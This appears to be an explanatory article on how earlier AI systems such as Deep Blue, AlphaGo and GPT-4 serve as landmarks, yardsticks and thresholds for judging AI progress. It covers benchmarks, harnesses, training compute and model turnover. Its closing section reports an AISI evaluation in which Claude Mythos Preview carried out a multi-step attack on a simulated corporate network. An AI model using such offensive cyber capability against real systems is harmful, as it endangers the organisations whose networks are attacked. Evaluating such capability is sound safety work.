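# How Earlier AI Systems Are Used as Reference Points for Judging AI Progress

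## What a reference system is and what it is used for

A reference system is an older AI system against which people compare newer ones. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Another is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. GPT-4 has probably been used in more of these comparisons than any other system.

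Researchers, journalists, executives and legislators compare AI systems with earlier ones because ability has no natural unit. An engineer can state a motor's output in watts, but there is no equivalent for skill at programming or answering questions about tax law. Buyers of early steam engines also lacked a unit, so James Watt rated the engines in horses. "As good as GPT-4" works in much the same way, and has the same weakness, because both horses and GPT-4 vary.

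### Systems, benchmarks and demonstrations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. "GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU" reports a system's result on a specific test, while "This new model is as good as GPT-4" uses GPT-4 itself as the standard. The second claim means something to a person who has used GPT-4 and has never seen an MMLU question, but it is less precise because it doesn't specify which tasks the new model does as well as GPT-4.

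A demonstration shows a system on tasks, or in conditions, that its presenters chose. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had one ready when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. An Anthropic engineer had asked the model to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. If the account is right, Fable 5.2 has done this at least once. But the account doesn't include another model's attempt at the same task, so it doesn't show how Fable 5.2 compares with other models.

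The article uses benchmark scores to show how far apart the systems are. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of programming work, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, against 56.3% for its predecessor Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are the reference systems here, though newer systems may soon replace them. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the company's own comparison put it 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

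That turnover is normal at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given date. In early December 2026, these are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top a widely used capability index. However, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard the index's publisher sets for its own employees. Which model leads depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their firm's benchmark of 206 specialist tasks but rated it poor at software engineering. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but still uses an older Claude model for most work.

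A comparison with "the best model" can go out of date within weeks. Most models serve as a point of comparison for a few months and then disappear from results tables. A few stay for years, long after anyone would choose them for work, and public claims about the speed of AI progress rely heavily on those few.

### Landmark, yardstick, threshold

People put old systems to three uses, and one system can serve in more than one of them.

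A *landmark* is a system used to date an achievement. Deep Blue usually marks the first time a computer beat the best human chess player in a match, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, marks the point when the general public took up language models. A landmark needs only an event and a date, so Deep Blue remained one even though IBM retired it after the match.

Using an old system as a *yardstick*, a fixed point from which to measure distance, requires much more of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, used GPT-4 this way when it tried to gauge how large an advance GPT-5, released in August 2025, was. It compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For each step, Epoch looked for benchmarks that were widely cited in the field at the time and that the older model struggled with. The tests therefore differ between the two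 steps, which are linked by GPT-4 as the newer model in one and the older model in the other.

Epoch also cites estimates for all three models from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. That length grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about 900 overall.

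Models can also serve as the fixed points of a numerical scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top, gives each model a single number estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Only the differences between values are meaningful. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, gives Fable 5.2 a value of 173.4, which puts it 23.4 points above GPT-5, somewhat more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch may revisit its calibration points as new models and benchmarks come in.

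A reference system can serve as a *threshold* that determines which systems a rule covers. In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Deciding whether a given system is covered takes more than a rough comparison, and the letter did not say how to measure "powerful".

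### The main reference systems

The table lists the systems mentioned most often. In the row for DeepSeek-R1, "open-weight" means that anyone may download and run the model's parameters.

| System | Developer | Date | Noted for | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | IBM | May 1997 | Beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match | Landmark |
| AlphaGo | Google DeepMind | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one | Landmark |
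| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | Wrote coherent paragraphs; OpenAI at first held back the full model | Yardstick |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | Took on new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions | Yardstick |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | Brought language models to a mass public | Landmark |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | High marks on professional and academic examinations | Yardstick, threshold |
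| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | Open-weight model that came close to a leading OpenAI model on mathematics and programming | Landmark |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Finding and exploiting flaws in software; Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations | Landmark, yardstick |

The last column is a judgement about each system's main uses, and people have surely used each one in other ways. The two game programs appear only as landmarks because they can't be tested on other kinds of task. Deep Blue, for example, only plays chess, so it can't be given a programming task and compared with a newer system. A language model can be given any task that someone can put into words, including tasks nobody had thought of when the model came out. GPT-2 is unusual because its abilities are trivial by current standards, and it is now used mainly as a target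 for people trying to train an equally good model for less money.

### What "as good as GPT-4" leaves open

Such a phrase needs qualifying because developers can keep adjusting a language model after release, often without changing its name. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, one token at a time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

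A *snapshot* is one dated version of a model. "GPT-4" covers several, including GPT-4-0314, from March 2023, and GPT-4-0613, from June 2023. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it could not obtain results for the March snapshot on three of its benchmarks. It substituted the June snapshot on two of them, one on science and one on mathematics. On the third, another mathematics test, the earliest version it could use was GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, which Epoch describes as a more substantial update. The substitutes were presumably better than the original, so the measured gap to GPT-5 is probably too small, and Epoch calls it a loose lower bound.

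Product names make this worse. ChatGPT is a product that has run on many different models, which is fine for a landmark and useless for a yardstick unless the speaker adds which model and when. The reverse also happens. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable carries extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. One score of 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks duly appears under the name Mythos 5.2 in the Hindustan Times and under Fable 5.2 in the list that thezvi gives. (Claude Mythos Preview, the system in the table, is an earlier model than either.)

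A model's score can also depend heavily on the *harness*, the software around the model during a test, which includes its instructions, the tools it can use, the way it stores notes and the limits on its time and steps. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% with a standard harness and 97.7% with one adapted to the provider's own software. The 79% was a record for the standard harness, but the 97.7% was below what OpenAI's Astra had scored with a provider's harness. So which of the two models ranks higher depends on the harness, even when neither model's parameters change.

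The choice of benchmark matters in a similar way, because each benchmark can only distinguish between systems within a limited range of ability. A benchmark is *saturated* when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU has been saturated for some time. GPT-4 scored 86% on it and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 93%, although the two are much further apart on harder tests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, reached 99%. Benchmarks also fail to separate systems that score near the minimum. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between a model's general ability and its score on each benchmark, and at both flat ends of the curve, models with widely different abilities get nearly the same score.

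Comparing AI systems across several generations is difficult because benchmarks become saturated. Epoch AI notes that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 could achieve a score worth reporting were saturated before GPT-5 came out. Few tests can therefore compare the two directly. But a reference system can remain useful after its original benchmarks are saturated. As long as somebody can still run GPT-4, testers can give it a benchmark written years after its release.

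*Training compute* avoids tests altogether. It is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, which specialists count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For models like GPT-3 a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so

6 × (1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

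Training compute measures what went into a model and only loosely indicates what the model can do. Legislators like it anyway because a developer can work it out before training begins, when there is no model to test. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to identify the general-purpose models whose developers have extra duties. This threshold is easy to apply to a new model whose developer keeps records, but harder to apply precisely to GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute and outsiders have to estimate it.

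## Chess and Go programs as measures of machine intelligence

Decades before language models existed, researchers judged computers by how well they played chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play the game. He chose chess because its rules and goal are exact, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Chess also suits digital computers because a program can store any position as 64 squares and the pieces on them.

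Checkers and Go have exact rules too, so Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains researchers' choice of chess mainly by the culture around the game. Most people in Europe and America knew chess, and many early programmers played it. Players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, so researchers had a stock of openings, endgames and puzzles to test a program on. Chess also took few resources to study. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a working program into 1,024 bytes of memory.

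Chess also had prestige, because educated people had long treated skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

### The rating scale

Chess had one more advantage that most AI research lacked, a number for every tournament player's strength. In the 1960s the US Chess Federation adopted the rating system of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physicist. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A player rated A who meets a player rated B can expect, per game,

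E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(B − A)/400</sup>) points.

In 1993 the strongest chess program, Deep Thought II, had a rating of about 2,550. Against a champion rated 2,820, its expected score under the Elo formula was 1/(1 + 10^(270/400)), or about 0.17 points a game, which comes to about one point over six games.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 10, a common value for leading players, Deep Thought II would have gained about 8 points by beating the champion and lost about 2 by losing. Because the formula uses only results, it works equally well for people and machines, but a rating doesn't show how a player finds its moves or what else it can do.

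Rating people and programs on one scale made it possible to measure the gap between them, as Stephen Coles did in *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article on the Dr. Dobb's site. By his figures, the best programs had gained 800 points in 20 years, while the best human players had gained about 40. He extended both trends as straight lines, which crossed in 1997 at a rating of about 2,820. He got the year right with some luck, because a program rated 2,550 in 1993 and gaining 40 points a year would not have reached 2,820 until about 2000.

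Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1957 Simon predicted that computers would overtake the world champion within ten years. In 1968 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told the Scottish champion David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would, and won. He was rated 2,440, and Coles notes that the best program of the late 1970s was far below that.

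### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod first compared chess to the fruit fly *Drosophila*, the standard laboratory animal of genetics, in 1965 or 1966. His institute in Moscow was then playing a match by telegraph against McCarthy's group at Stanford University, which the Chessprogramming wiki records as a 3–1 win for Moscow. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, recalled that Kronrod may have used the phrase to defend himself against complaints from physicists who wanted the computer time. Kronrod eventually lost his post as director over such complaints.

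McCarthy explained the comparison with an imaginary objection to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who began breeding fruit flies for genetics around 1910. The objection was that Morgan should study elephants instead, because they are far more useful than flies. Morgan could have replied that flies produce a new generation in two weeks and that thousands of them can live in a bottle. Chess was supposed to be similarly convenient for people who wanted to understand thinking. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell held that a chess program was valuable only to the extent that it simulated human thought.

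Ensmenger takes the comparison between chess and the fruit fly further than its inventors did. He points out that the fly steered genetics towards the problems it suited, such as how traits pass from parents to offspring, and away from others, such as how embryos develop. He argues that chess similarly steered AI research towards deep search.

Shannon described two kinds of chess program. A Type A program examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while a Type B program examines only promising lines, as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type B but worked out only Type A in detail. Type A uses a procedure called minimax. The program lists its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on, then gives each final position a score, with higher numbers better for White. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick the move that is best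 for itself.

Suppose White can play move X or move Y. After X, Black's replies lead to scores of +3 and −2 for White. After Y, they lead to +1 and 0. Black would choose the reply worth −2 after X and the one worth 0 after Y, so White should play Y, even though X could lead to the highest score. If a program has already found that Y is worth 0, it can reject X as soon as it finds the reply worth −2, without checking any others. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, never changes the program's choice.

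No computer can follow every line of play to the end of a chess game. With about 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in a typical game, the number of possible sequences has more than 130 digits. A chess program has to stop early and estimate which side is ahead, for example by counting a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9.

Minimax was robust and easy to program, and it played better on each faster computer without needing new ideas. Chess 4.0, a minimax program, won the first computer championships of the early 1970s, and programmers almost entirely abandoned Type B. According to Ensmenger, competition had replaced the original purpose. Studies of human players suggested that they rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. Programs that imitated this might have taught researchers something about thinking, but they lost tournaments. Rising ratings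 also let researchers show progress to a public and funders who had grown sceptical of AI.

Ensmenger makes a strong case about computer chess, but a weaker one about AI as a whole. According to a Computer History Museum essay on games and AI, search was already losing its place as the field's main theme in the 1980s. Many researchers had turned to expert systems, which apply large collections of if-then rules written with the help of human specialists. Chess programmers, meanwhile, were turning to special hardware for faster search. Computer chess seems to have been moving away from the rest of AI rather than setting its direction.

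McCarthy complained in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory, that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. He wrote that this would have produced some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy named specific techniques that programmers had abandoned. Early chess programs discarded unpromising moves before examining them, but programmers gave this up in about 1969 because the programs sometimes discarded good moves. An early Soviet program could also recognise that a move resembled one that had failed in a similar position, whereas the programs of the 1990s rejected the same bad move millions of times. And no chess program divided the board into regions, as people do. McCarthy proposed a thought experiment to show why this mattered.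 On a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well, but existing programs could no longer search deeply. As a remedy, he proposed a tournament with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines.

Others thought the trade-off was worthwhile. Schaeffer (2001), who worked on game programs himself, called games research one of AI's success stories and credited better algorithms as well as faster hardware. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists advances that spread to other areas of computing, including search methods and the use of many processors at once. Neither defence really addresses McCarthy's criticism, since he didn't deny that chess had produced good engineering. He wanted to know how a player could do well with far less computation, and tournaments gave researchers no incentive to study that.

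### Deep Blue, 1997

IBM's Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. In their rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. Kasparov resigned the sixth game after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match 3½–2½.

The machine described in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips that only searched chess positions. IBM's own history, also titled *Deep Blue*, gives the usual figure of 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues measured an average of 126 million in the match's longer searches, with a peak of 330 million. In three minutes, the machine could examine all lines of play to a depth of about 12 turns, six for each side.

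Deep Blue won mostly by brute force, but a good deal of human chess knowledge also went into the victory. Its designers had it search about two turns less deeply overall so that it could follow selected lines much further. After the defeat of 1996 they more than doubled the number of chips, but they spent most of their time on the part of the system that scores positions. The new version recognised over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400, and the designers added some of these to correct weaknesses that Kasparov and another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had exposed.

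Deep Blue beat Kasparov narrowly. It scored 58% of the points, which by Elo's formula corresponds to a rating about 58 points above his. If the last game had gone the other way, its rating would have come out about 58 points below his. Ratings had helped make chess attractive to researchers, but Deep Blue, the most famous chess machine, had played too few games to receive one when IBM took it apart after the match.

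In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it would rather discuss poetry. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the prediction seemed far-fetched to him even at the time. After the 1996 match, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

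The Spokesman-Review reported a sharper disagreement that February. Simon said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. The philosopher John Searle dismissed the idea, arguing that chess is mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. Searle's point is true in principle, but it does little to settle whether Deep Blue was thinking, since no player, human or machine, can calculate the best move in most positions.

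After Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, people still disagreed about whether chess programs were intelligent. Monty Newborn, who had organised computer chess tournaments for decades, ranked the result with the first aeroplane flight and the moon landing. In October 1997, Stanford University announced that he would speak at a symposium and described him as arguing that programs like Deep Blue think when they play. Deep Blue's designers claimed less, saying that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would have the sense to run but the machine would stay where it was.

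### AlphaGo, 2016

Attention then moved to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player may have up to 361 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, so searching every sequence of moves quickly becomes infeasible. Estimating who is winning is also much harder, because Go has no measure as simple as counting the pieces in chess.

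Forecasts for Go programs were cautious. In 1989 McCarthy judged the best chess program to be three levels below Kasparov and the best Go program twenty levels below the Go champion. He thought a Go program would have to split the board into groups of stones and analyse each one separately. In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, said a computer victory might take a hundred years or more, as Smithsonian Magazine later recalled. In ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002), the Go programmer David Fotland said a strong Go program would reveal more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would. ChessBase itself expected brute force to produce one first.

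Go programs improved slowly for most of this period. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new search method was making them competitive with strong players by 2007, but in 2011 Ensmenger still rated the best programs as advanced amateurs. In 2014 Crazy Stone, one of the leading programs, lost a five-game match to a strong amateur. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. The following March, nineteen years after Hut's estimate of a hundred years, it beat Lee Sedol, winning every game but the fourth of five, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. In May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

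AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, the broad class of programs that includes today's language models. One network learned from strong human players' games to pick out promising moves, and another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo improved both networks partly by playing against itself, and its search concentrated on the lines they favoured. DeepMind's researchers reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

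AlphaGo was much closer to Shannon's Type B than any program that had won at chess. It also revived the early discarding of moves that McCarthy had wanted, but nobody had programmed it to divide the board into groups, which he had thought necessary. ChessBase's forecast was also wrong, because search alone wasn't enough.

In China, where Go originated, the match mattered politically. The investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee called it the country's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race in 1957. According to the Computer History Museum, he argues that AlphaGo's victory led China to put billions of dollars into AI research to catch up with the United States. The timing fits his argument, since the Chinese government published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat. But the Chinese search company Baidu had opened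 a deep-learning institute in 2013, so at least part of the effort began before the match. AlphaGo probably sped it up, but it is hard to tell by how much.

### The AI effect

People often stop counting a feat as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Search, for example, was once the central method of AI, but now it finds driving routes and few people think of it as AI. Shannon wrote in 1950 that if a computer played good chess, people would have to either accept that machines can think or narrow their idea of thinking.

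One explanation is that critics move the standard whenever a machine meets it, treating chess as the height of human intellect until Deep Blue won, and then Go as the true test. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) argued that the common objection that the machine only searched "blindly" through millions of positions was unfair, because any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that aren't themselves intelligent. A grandmaster may well choose a move by comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. This feels like insight to him because he is unaware of the comparisons, but the same procedure would look blind in a computer. Critics who stop calling a machine intelligent once they can see how it works have set a standard that no machine could meet.

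The other explanation is that the feat turned out not to need the ability that people thought it showed. Hofstadter's 1979 speculation supports this, because it was a definite claim and Deep Blue refuted it by beating the world champion while being unable to do anything else. Giving up a belief after such a result isn't cheating. In *Why the Deep Blues?*, Lanier suggests that the belief was attractive because people are bad at chess and so are impressed by it, whereas they take understanding sentences for granted because it comes easily to them, although it is much harder to program.

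The dates also count against the charge of shifting the standard, because Hofstadter, Coles and McCarthy all stated their doubts before Kasparov's defeat. Hofstadter's best-known remark on the subject, "My God, I used to think chess required thought", comes from a newspaper article of February 1996, fifteen months before the defeat, although it is often presented as a reaction to it, including by Ensmenger, who cites the article. In 1994 Coles, who was looking forward to a computer champion, expected it to mean "sadly, not much" for the rest of AI. In 1989 McCarthy had already singled out Go as the harder problem, one that needed different methods.

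The second explanation therefore fits Deep Blue better. McDermott largely agreed, even though he defended blind search. He thought Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. This standard is fair because a machine could conceivably meet it.

AlphaGo could only play Go, and by the standard applied to Deep Blue, its victory was no better evidence of general intelligence. But its method had wider uses than that of Deep Blue, whose chips could only search chess positions. Neural networks were already recognising faces and speech, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a method related to AlphaGo's to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

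Neither chess nor Go provided a scale for measuring progress in other areas. Coles had anticipated this in Dr. Dobb's, where he named language, robotics and common-sense reasoning as the next great challenges. He pointed out that none of them had anything like a chess rating, and that working out how to measure progress would be part of the problem.

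## How certain language models became the usual points of comparison

Coles said that language was one of the fields with no equivalent of a chess rating. Language still had none when large language models appeared, so people had to judge new models against earlier ones. Epoch AI's capability index covers 168 models released since January 2023, but only a handful of models have become familiar enough to serve as points of comparison.

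Five conditions seem to help a language model become a common point of comparison. The model is visibly better than anything people have used before, and many people can try it. Its name has a number, which prompts comparison with the versions before and after it. Its developer publishes scores for others to beat, and the model stays ahead long enough for the comparison to become a habit. GPT-4 met all five, and the other well-known models met only some of them.

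### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford recalls it as the first language model that could write coherent paragraphs and roughly stay on topic. Anyone could see the improvement by reading a page of its output. OpenAI also published scores, but GPT-2 became famous for its text samples.

The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI at first released only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI intended this *staged release* to give researchers time to study each version, and to watch for abuse, before the next one came out.

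No disaster followed, and GPT-2 became a common example of a false alarm. People recalled it in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi wrote that GPT-2 was harmless and that the worry "sounds funny now", although he thought it was reasonable because OpenAI did not know then what it had. He called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer did not initially release to the public. This isn't quite right, since OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 on the first day.

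GPT-2's harmlessness is weak evidence against later warnings, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never arrives. OpenAI also had only a general concern about the effects of easily produced text, whereas Anthropic could point to particular flaws that its model had found in particular programs.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Wildeford describes it as the more useful model. It could follow instructions to some extent and do rudimentary reasoning when given a few examples. But OpenAI did not release the parameters, and developers had to join a waiting list to use the model over the internet, so GPT-3 became a standard comparison almost only among programmers and researchers.

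GPT-3 also turned the name into a series. After two large jumps in a row, people expected each new number to bring another. According to Wildeford, the numbers came to indicate size too, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were each supposed to use ten times as much "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) as the one before.

ChatGPT was a smaller technical step. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been paying to use similar models for months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a free website where anyone could type a question and get an answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it passed a million users within five days. By August 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, and Wildeford estimates that about 98% of them paid nothing.

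Most of ChatGPT's early users had never tried a language model, so they had no earlier one to compare it with. OpenAI also launched it without a table of benchmark results, which is another reason it is a poor point of comparison.

The history of o3, a later OpenAI model, shows how much access matters. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 with benchmark results far above what people expected, but didn't release it until April 2025. Wildeford found the release underwhelming compared with the demonstration.

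### GPT-4 and "GPT-4 class"

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT subscribers could use it that day, and OpenAI published its scores on a long list of exams and benchmarks. Wildeford highlights its usefulness as an assistant to programmers and its performance on a bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 then went almost a year without a clear rival, so companies that launched competing models in 2023 were all trying to match it.

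As other models caught up with GPT-4, "GPT-4 class" became a measure of capability. In July 2024 the programmer Willison passed on an observation by the writer Drew Breunig that the best models were all converging on "GPT-4 class capabilities" and competing on speed and price instead. This was true of both private and openly licensed models.

People who used the phrase rarely defined it. Most seem to have meant that a model handled everyday work, such as answering questions, summarising documents and writing short programs, about as well as GPT-4. A small, cheap model could qualify, and Breunig argued that such models increasingly did. But because people had also come to associate the numbers in OpenAI's series with size, the phrase could also describe a model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4. Both meanings fit the same models in early 2023, when only a very large model could match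 GPT-4. As developers learned to get the same ability with less compute, more models fit the first meaning but not the second.

Epoch AI's index gives some support to the idea of convergence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the index in the summer of 2024, is fixed at 130. Epoch AI puts the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, at 129.3, with an uncertainty range of 127.0 to 133.3, so the two are too close to rank reliably. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, has a value of 137.5, which is about 8 points above that GPT-4o, or two-fifths of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Because OpenAI had kept using the number 4 for better models, "GPT-4 class" was by then imprecise without a date.

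In his note, Willison also asked whether "GPT-5 class models" would bring a sizeable leap. GPT-5 was still thirteen months away, so the phrase could only mean whatever the next big jump turned out to be. Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 in turn, and decided that each fell short. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, people judged it partly by what they had come to expect from the name.

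Wildeford thinks o1 would have been the best choice for the name. It belonged to the first family of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and he considers it the closest equivalent to the earlier jumps to GPT-3 and GPT-4. But o1 never became a common point of comparison outside the field, probably partly because people unfamiliar with it couldn't tell from its name whether it was better or worse than GPT-4.

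### A year at the top, then seven weeks

Epoch AI has identified the model with the highest index value at each date since GPT-4's release. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models led, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median lead was about seven weeks. The table gives the six longest leads. Its last column is calculated from Epoch's dates.

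| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
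| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times" and takes this as a sign of fiercer competition and smaller jumps. The claim about smaller jumps is sound. Epoch AI finds that the highest value on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of seven weeks corresponds to a gain of about 2 points. Users are unlikely to notice a difference that small, and it is much smaller than Epoch's uncertainty about most models.

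The evidence for fiercer competition is weaker, because the lead often passed from one OpenAI model to another. Together, o1-mini and o1 kept the company in the lead for 194 days. GPT-5 then lost the lead by less than half a point to GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that does more computation per answer. Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Its record also uses today's estimates of each model's ability, which people didn't have at the time. It doesn't cover models released before 2023, so it can't show whether GPT-3 led for even longer than GPT-4.

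None of this eliminates the difference between 352 days and 98. GPT-4 led for about a year, which gave researchers, journalists and rival companies time to keep comparing other models with it. A model that leads for seven weeks may be compared with only one round of new releases. Models that become a standard point of comparison, as GPT-4 did, are therefore probably rarer now.

A model can become a landmark without leading for long, or at all. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model, never led Epoch's index because it came out during o1's 98 days at the top, but it is much better known than o1.

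### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become just a new way to signal "most powerful", and whether the talk of danger hid a shortage of computers to run the model.

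The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided some of the first evidence from outside the company. It tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network without help. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS, notes that no other model had ever finished it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

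If that average covers the same ten attempts, the seven unsuccessful ones averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two averages would then come from the three complete runs. Those runs matter more than the average for judging danger, because an attack that stops halfway may achieve nothing.

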